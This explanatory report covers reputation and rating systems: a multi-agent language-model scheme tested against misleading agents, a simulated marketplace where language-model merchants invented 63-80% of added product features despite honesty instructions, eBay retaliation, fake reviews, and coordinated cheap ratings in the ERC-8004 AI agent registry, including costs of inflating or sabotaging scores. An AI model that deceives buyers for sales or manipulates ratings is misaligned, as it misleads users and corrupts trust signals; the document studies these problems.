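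To rate a witness, an agent compares the witness's estimate of an actor with its own. It divides the difference between the two estimates by their combined uncertainty, and lowers its trust in the witness if the result exceeds a set limit. It gives reports less weight than its own observations. It also gradually discounts old evidence, which would prevent the kind of long-term decline that affects honest witnesses under EscRepVote.

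But the comparison can penalise an honest victim. Suppose Ann has received 20 good answers from Carol and no bad ones, so she estimates the chance of a bad answer at 1/22, or about 5%. Bob has dealt with Carol once and received a bad answer, so his estimate is 2/3. The difference is about 2.6 times the combined uncertainty. If the limit were 2, Ann would lower her trust in Bob even though his report was accurate. Carol could exploit this by treating most agents well and cheating a few.

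Li and colleagues tested RAPS by adding agents that gave misleading answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The table shows the percentage of questions the group answered correctly.

| Truthful agents | Misleading agents | RAPS | RAPS without ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 |
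| 5 | 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 |

RAPS still scored 83% when most of the agents were hostile, which no method that follows the majority could do. Each agent uses a language model to judge the answers it receives, which gives it some independent knowledge of the truth. The underlying model scored 81.7% alone, so a group could reach roughly that level just by ignoring the attackers. An agent judging a report about a private deal would have no such independent knowledge.

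The experiment also mainly tests whether agents can spot bad partners. The attackers were told to mislead the group with their answers, not to lie about one another, so the results support rating agents by the quality of their work but provide little evidence about how well the separate rating of witnesses works.

### Merchants, buyers and mistaken complaints

Product listings offer another test of cheap talk, since a merchant can claim almost anything about its goods for free. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models write the listings. The merchants knew some of each product's real features and could add others. Under competitive pressure, they invented 63% to 80% of what they added, depending on the model, despite instructions to be honest.

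The buyers were easy to mislead. Yang and colleagues showed four language models an honest listing alongside a copy with invented features added. Even with one invented feature, the least credulous model, Gemma 3, chose the false listing 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at least 95% of the time, regardless of how many features were invented. Cai and Wang's student receivers were also too trusting, but these buyers seem to have made almost no allowance for the seller's motive.

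The platform in this simulation cannot check the products. It sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a rule called CARP to penalise dishonest merchants without punishing honest ones for these mistakes. If r is a merchant's reputation between 0 and 1, and D is the share of its buyers who complain, its reputation falls in each round by

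c(1 + λr) × (D − τ),

or not at all if D is below τ. The platform chooses the overall severity c. In the main simulations, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and τ was 7.5%, so ordinary errors led to no penalty. Buyers were also less likely to question a trusted merchant's claims. The rule makes up for this by penalising each excess complaint more when r is high. With λ at about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with no reputation.

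Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the standard beta reputation formula and 91% under a constant penalty. Without the allowance for mistaken complaints, CARP would have cut their sales to 89%. A merchant that calculated perfectly could still invent just enough to stay below τ. Yang and colleagues estimate that such a merchant would mislead about 2% of buyers, rising to 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common.

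The penalty's effect on honesty depended on the feedback merchants received. Yang and colleagues gave some merchants a general reminder to reflect and others a note about their own falling reputation and sales. The note, which stayed in the merchant's memory, suggested reconsidering whatever might have caused the fall but did not mention honesty. The penalty barely changed how much merchants invented when they received the general reminder. When they received the note, the invented share fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

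These merchants often failed to connect their lost sales with their false claims until something drew their attention to the loss, whereas game theory usually assumes that agents will work out how a penalty affects their interests. Witnesses may respond the same way to penalties for false reports. If so, a mechanism like EscRepVote would still help by giving liars less influence, but it wouldn't reliably discourage lying.

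CARP treats unjustified complaints as random errors, so it offers no protection against a rival that files them on purpose. An honest merchant usually receives mistaken complaints from 5% of its buyers, and penalties begin at 7.5%. A rival could therefore start to damage the merchant's reputation by adding false complaints from more than about 2.5% of the merchant's buyers. The damage would be greatest for the most trusted merchants, because the rule that stops them from exploiting their good name also magnifies the effect of every false complaint against them.

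## Records from marketplaces and from a registry for AI agents

Buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, so a seller who got a bad rating could give one back. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, had no way to answer a mistaken complaint.

### Retaliation on eBay

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 completed eBay sales from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. After each sale, the buyer and seller could each give the other a positive, neutral or negative rating. eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could see the other's rating first.

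About 70% of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of sales, but both rated in 64%. Sellers in particular tended to wait for the buyer to rate first.

| | Partner had not yet rated | Partner had already rated |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 68% | 74% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 51% | 87% |

The correlation between the two parties' ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. A bad sale may produce some correlation by annoying both parties, but that doesn't explain why the order matters so much. Half of the negative ratings that sellers gave after receiving one came within about 18 hours, compared with three days when the buyer's rating had been positive.

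Counts from Bolton and colleagues give a rough idea of the risk a dissatisfied buyer took by rating first. They call a rating problematic if it was neutral, negative or later withdrawn. In 4,924 sales both parties left problematic ratings, and the seller rated second in more than 85% of these. In another 3,239 only the buyer's rating was problematic, and the buyer rated after the seller in more than 70% of those. So when a dissatisfied buyer rated first and the seller then rated too, the seller's rating was problematic at least 81% of the time.

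Some of those sellers may have had real grievances, but they also had other reasons to retaliate. Bolton and colleagues mention anger and the wish to deter later buyers from complaining, since those buyers could see from a seller's record that complaints led to retaliation. eBay would also remove a pair of ratings if both traders agreed, so a seller could retaliate and then offer to have both ratings removed. This resembles the extortion in Barron and Guo's model, except that the threat comes after the buyer's report and the seller wants a withdrawal instead of money.

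Retaliation damages the record mainly by deterring buyers from complaining. Among the roughly 460,000 sales in which both parties rated, fewer than 2% of buyers left a problematic rating. These data don't show how many other buyers were unhappy but didn't report it, though each of them lowered the detection rate.

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on two remedies. One was to hide ratings until neither trader could react to the other's. The other was to keep the existing system and add a separate set of ratings that only buyers could give. Both carried a risk, because traders also rate in return for good ratings. Without that habit, fewer satisfied traders might leave ratings, and the record could go from having too few complaints to having too many.

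Researchers tested the remedies in laboratory markets before eBay changed its rating system. In those markets, changing who saw which ratings, and when, made reputations more accurate, trust higher and trade more efficient. In 2007, eBay adopted the ratings that only buyers give.

Letting only buyers leave ratings stops sellers from retaliating, but it doesn't stop a buyer from threatening a bad rating to get a refund. Sellers told Bolton and colleagues that buyers did this. The researchers had only anecdotes and thought misconduct by sellers was the bigger problem, since buyers pay before the goods are sent.

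### Finding fake reviews without knowing which are fake

Retaliatory ratings come from real sales, but a fake review may describe a stay or a meal that never happened, and researchers rarely find out who wrote it. In 2004, however, an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the names of book reviewers, some of whom were the books' authors and publishers.

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) estimates fake reviewing without classifying individual reviews, by comparing the same hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but only someone who had booked at least one night there through Expedia in the previous six months could review it on Expedia. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore required a card payment, and the company knew who had paid.

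A simple comparison of the two sites would not be enough, because their users may have different tastes. Suppose bad reviews make up 25% of a hotel's total on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. That gap of 10 percentage points may only mean that TripAdvisor attracts harsher critics. But suppose the gap is 6 points for hotels with no competitor nearby and 10 points for hotels with one. Harsher critics can't account for the extra 4 points unless they are especially hard on hotels with neighbours. (These percentages are invented to show the method.)

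Mayzlin and colleagues expected independent hotels with small owners to post the most fake reviews on TripAdvisor, because an owner with many hotels risks more if it is caught. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no neighbours. The average hotel in their sample had 120 reviews, of which 37 gave five stars and 30 gave one or two. Six fake negative reviews would be a fifth of those 30, so false reports from rivals were not a minor problem.

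These estimates are differences between types of hotel, so they don't give the total number of fake reviews, which would be higher if chains also faked them. The estimates also assume that users of the two sites feel the same way about independent hotels. If TripAdvisor's users liked independents more, that could explain the extra praise, but it would less easily explain the extra criticism of neighboring hotels.

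Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, relied instead on Yelp's own filter, which hides reviews it classes as suspicious. It had hidden about 16% of the restaurant reviews they studied. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, had more hidden positive reviews, and restaurants facing more competition had more hidden negative ones. Chains had fewer hidden positive reviews. The filter makes mistakes, and a careful forger will learn to avoid whatever triggers it, so Luca and Zervas also looked at businesses that a Yelp sting had caught trying to buy reviews, and found a similar pattern.

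He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, monitored the places where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, mostly private Facebook groups, and tracked the ratings of the products being promoted. A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back. Ratings and sales rose for a short time. Once the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many of the products were poor. This is the most direct evidence of the three, but it covers only sellers who recruit where researchers can observe them.

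A fourth approach is to look for signs of fakery in the text. Mayzlin and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Myle Ott and others hired people to write fake hotel reviews and found that genuine reviews included more about the layout of rooms. But the hired writers had never been to the hotels. A hotel's own staff, who are the people with a reason to write fakes, could easily describe the rooms.

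The three studies of real markets identify fake reviews in different ways, but all find that businesses post or buy fake praise when they have little reputation to lose, and that they use fake criticism against competitors close enough to take their customers.

### A registry that anyone can write to

ERC-8004 is a standard for identifying and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. Its contracts, the programs that run it, have been live since January 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that by October, owners had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain markets for AI agents.

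Most of those identities are probably not working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, including 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. A single stock description of a trading agent accounted for 49,187 of all registered agents.

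The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The identity is a token, so its owner can transfer it, and the ratings stay attached to it. The reputation registry records each rating as a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and the address of the wallet that sent the rating. A witness can optionally add a link to a file with evidence, such as a record of payment, but the contract does not check the file.

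The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, which would provide some ground truth. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy on any of the three blockchains. Alchemy, a company that sells blockchain services, reports that the developers withdrew it for rework.

Any wallet may rate any agent, except wallets belonging to the agent's owner or approved operators. Only the wallet that sent a rating can revoke it, and the revoked rating stays visible, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026). Anyone, including the agent's owner, can reply to a rating.

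Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* restricted ratings in two ways that the live contract does not. In the first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this step and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but warned that fake identities could still inflate a reputation.

Requiring an agent to authorise feedback about itself would have stopped strangers from inventing encounters with it, but would not have stopped the agent from approving its own fake customers. Dropping the rule therefore mainly made false accusations easier, since false praise was already easy. However, the rule would also have let an agent that planned to cheat a client take the job and withhold authorisation for the client's feedback.

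The standard leaves others to decide what the labels mean, how to combine ratings, and which witnesses to believe. The contract will average an agent's ratings, but whoever requests the average must list the wallets to include. The designers expected other developers to build services that rate the witnesses. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet, though some sites do simpler filtering.

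Quicknode's own site, for example, gives less weight to wallets with little history and ignores values outside the range from 0 to 100. It also marks an agent down if witnesses often revoke their ratings of it. A rival could use that rule against an honest agent by posting ratings and then revoking them, paying only for the transactions.

The numbers are hard to interpret without agreed labels. On Ethereum, some witnesses used a scale up to 5 under the label "review" and others used a scale up to 100. Most of the values above 100 on Base were revenue figures. All 2,946 ratings labelled "trade" on Base were 0 and all 957 labelled "miner-vouch" were 1, so neither label helps an audience tell one agent from another.

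### What Xiong and colleagues measured

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Witnesses | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Witnesses flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged witnesses | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
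| Rated agents left with no ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median price of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents get their entire reputation from witnesses whom Xiong and colleagues suspect of acting together. On Ethereum, the larger problem is that few agents have been rated at all. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted about 34,000 agents there by 9 June 2026. About 95% had no ratings, and about 90% of the rest had only one witness.

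### The price of a good score

The live contract accepts almost any number as a rating, so one extreme rating can greatly change an agent's mean. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

A site that ignores values outside 0 to 100 would prevent this, but not a slower attack. Suppose an agent has n ratings averaging m, and its owner wants the average to reach a target T. After k more ratings of 100, the average is (nm + 100k)/(n + k). Setting this equal to T gives

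k = n(T − m) / (100 − T),

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with 4 ratings averaging 80 that wants to reach 90 needs 4 × 10/10 = 4 more ratings of 100. The eight ratings then add up to 720, an average of 90. At the median prices, this costs about one cent on Base and 22 cents on Ethereum.

Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100. On each blockchain, the median agent could reach a score of 90 with one more top rating, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Reaching 90 therefore costs the median agent the price of one rating, from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum. So few ratings are needed because agents have only two to seven on average. For example, an agent whose only rating is 80 reaches 90 with one rating of 100.

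The same arithmetic shows that ruining a good score usually takes fewer ratings than earning one, because a rating can fall much further below a high target than it can rise above it. Lowering an average of m over n ratings to T takes n(m − T)/T ratings of zero. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 85 needs 50 ratings of 100 to reach 90, but a rival can push an agent with 100 ratings averaging 95 below 90 with six zeros.

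Few agents have much money at stake yet. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is small even though it is 259 times the price of a rating, a ratio that makes an attack look profitable. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether anyone had lost money because of a manipulated score.

### How reliable is the flag?

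A wallet normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency before it can post anything. Xiong and colleagues traced where each witness's wallet first got this currency. They flagged witnesses whose funding came from the same source, directly or through other wallets, and also counted matches across blockchains.

This test may wrongly flag honest people. Many users get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which can pay thousands of customers from one wallet, so two strangers who used the same exchange would appear to share a funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude funding that comes from contracts, but they describe no such exception for exchanges. A company that sets up wallets for its customers would cause the same problem.

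This matters more on some blockchains than on others. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. Nearly three-quarters of those ratings gave the same score, 70, and the wallets posted 6,295 of them within 24 hours. Customers whose only connection was using the same exchange would not behave like this. An audience should count the 20 wallets as one witness, whatever their owner's purpose.

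The evidence is weakest on Ethereum. The published totals there work out to an average of about 11 ratings per unflagged witness and fewer than three per flagged witness. Throwaway accounts would write that few ratings, but so would ordinary people who tried the registry once or twice. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged witnesses averaged about 630 ratings each.

The test can also miss coordinated groups. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 80 wallets that one operator had funded through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents ratings of 100, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions. Because the test ignores money from contracts, it could miss a group like this unless the wallets were linked in some other way.

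The few ratings that cite a payment show how uncertain the flag can be. There are 770 of these on Base, and 713 come from flagged witnesses, about the same proportion as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues matched the payment code in 669 of the 770 to a real transfer, nearly always into the escrow account of one marketplace for agents. At least 612 of the ratings from flagged witnesses therefore cite a real payment.

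This has several possible explanations. The witnesses may be genuine customers whose wallets the same company funded. One party may have paid itself through the marketplace so it could rate its own agents. Or someone may have copied the codes from other people's payments, which are public. The data don't show which explanation is correct, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to use payment as proof of honesty.

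A report can be true even when evidence for it is missing. Xiong and colleagues checked whether witnesses on Base had ever sent a payment in USDC, a digital dollar, by the method used in x402, a common payment system for agents. Only 6.2% had, and those witnesses wrote 5.1% of the ratings. But clients can pay in other ways, and much of what agents do is not recorded on a blockchain. People who replied to OB-David's analysis raised this objection, and OB-David agreed that it was a serious limitation on Ethereum, where transactions cost more.

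The payment figures partly support them. Zhang and colleagues report that x402 handled more than 160 million payments by agents in the year before June 2026, but fewer than 800 ratings on the three blockchains cite a payment. Agents evidently often buy without rating the seller, so the ratings are a poor sample of what agents do. That doesn't make the existing ratings any more trustworthy.

Some witnesses may also be monitoring services rather than customers. Many labels concern whether an agent responds or how risky its contracts look, which a program can check without buying anything. If a monitoring service used several wallets to rate a long list of agents, its ratings would be coordinated and would look that way, but they might still be accurate. So the share of flagged ratings is not an estimate of the share of false ones.

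The effect on scores fits this more cautious reading. Xiong and colleagues recalculated the averages of agents that had ratings from both flagged and unflagged witnesses. Without the flagged ratings, the median agent's score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if those ratings were false praise. It hardly changed on Base, and it rose by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain, where the flagged ratings had been lowering agents' scores. A program that gives nearly every agent 70 would have that effect even if nobody meant it to accuse them.

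Two other findings cast doubt on the ratings without relying on the flag. On Base, 41% of rated agents had no link to a registration file when the study ended. Customers who found these agents in the registry would see no description of what they did and no contact address, though customers might have reached them through another platform. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. Witnesses on the two blockchains may have been rating different qualities, but someone looking for a trustworthy agent can't use either score without knowing which quality it measures.

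### What the marketplaces have that the registry lacks

Expedia reviewers needed a payment card and a booking. In the registry, a new wallet costs nothing beyond the fees for using it. Mayzlin and colleagues noted in 2014 that people were advertising fake hotel reviews for $5 each. At the median prices Xiong and colleagues measured, $5 buys about 90 ratings on Ethereum or 1,850 on Base.

An agent with a ruined score can register again, so an accusation can do much harm only to agents with a long record worth keeping. Honest agents are more likely to have such a record.

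eBay began with a rule much like the registry's. When it introduced ratings in 1996, any member could rate any other, whether or not they had traded. It ended this in 1999 and 2000 and tied every rating to a sale. Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 do something similar by requiring each rating to refer to a payment or task that can be checked.

How much proof of purchase would help depends on who receives the payment. Someone who wants to accuse a rival falsely must first give the rival money by buying from it. Someone who wants to praise their own agent can buy from it and get the money back, less any fees. Amazon sellers do nearly the same when they refund the reviewers they recruit. Proof of purchase should therefore deter false accusations more than false praise. To limit false praise as well, the audience would need a rule under which payments among an attacker's own accounts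 earn no trust from anyone else, as in Zhang and colleagues' protocol.

A platform's operator can act on what it learns about false reviews. Yelp hides suspicious reviews, Amazon deletes some of those that sellers have bought, and eBay changed its rules for everyone after learning how sellers were retaliating. No one can delete a rating from the registry, though its sender can revoke it. Quicknode presents this as an advantage, because a platform can't invent praise for a favoured client or suppress criticism of it. The concern is reasonable, since operators have their own interests. In 2012 Britain's advertising regulator told TripAdvisor to stop claiming that its reviews were honest and came from real travellers, because it could not be sure of either.

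But an agent that is falsely accused in the registry can only attach a reply. Each site that shows the agent's score decides whether to discount the accusation, and the sites use different rules, so the agent may have to dispute it many times.

Xiong and colleagues propose a default filter that groups witnesses by who funded their wallets, or by a certified identity, and limits each group's influence. Grouping by funder would have made the 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain count as one. But the weakness of their flag would then penalize honest customers. If a thousand of them had withdrawn money from the same exchange wallet, they would have to share one group's influence, while an attacker who used ten exchanges could have a share in ten groups.
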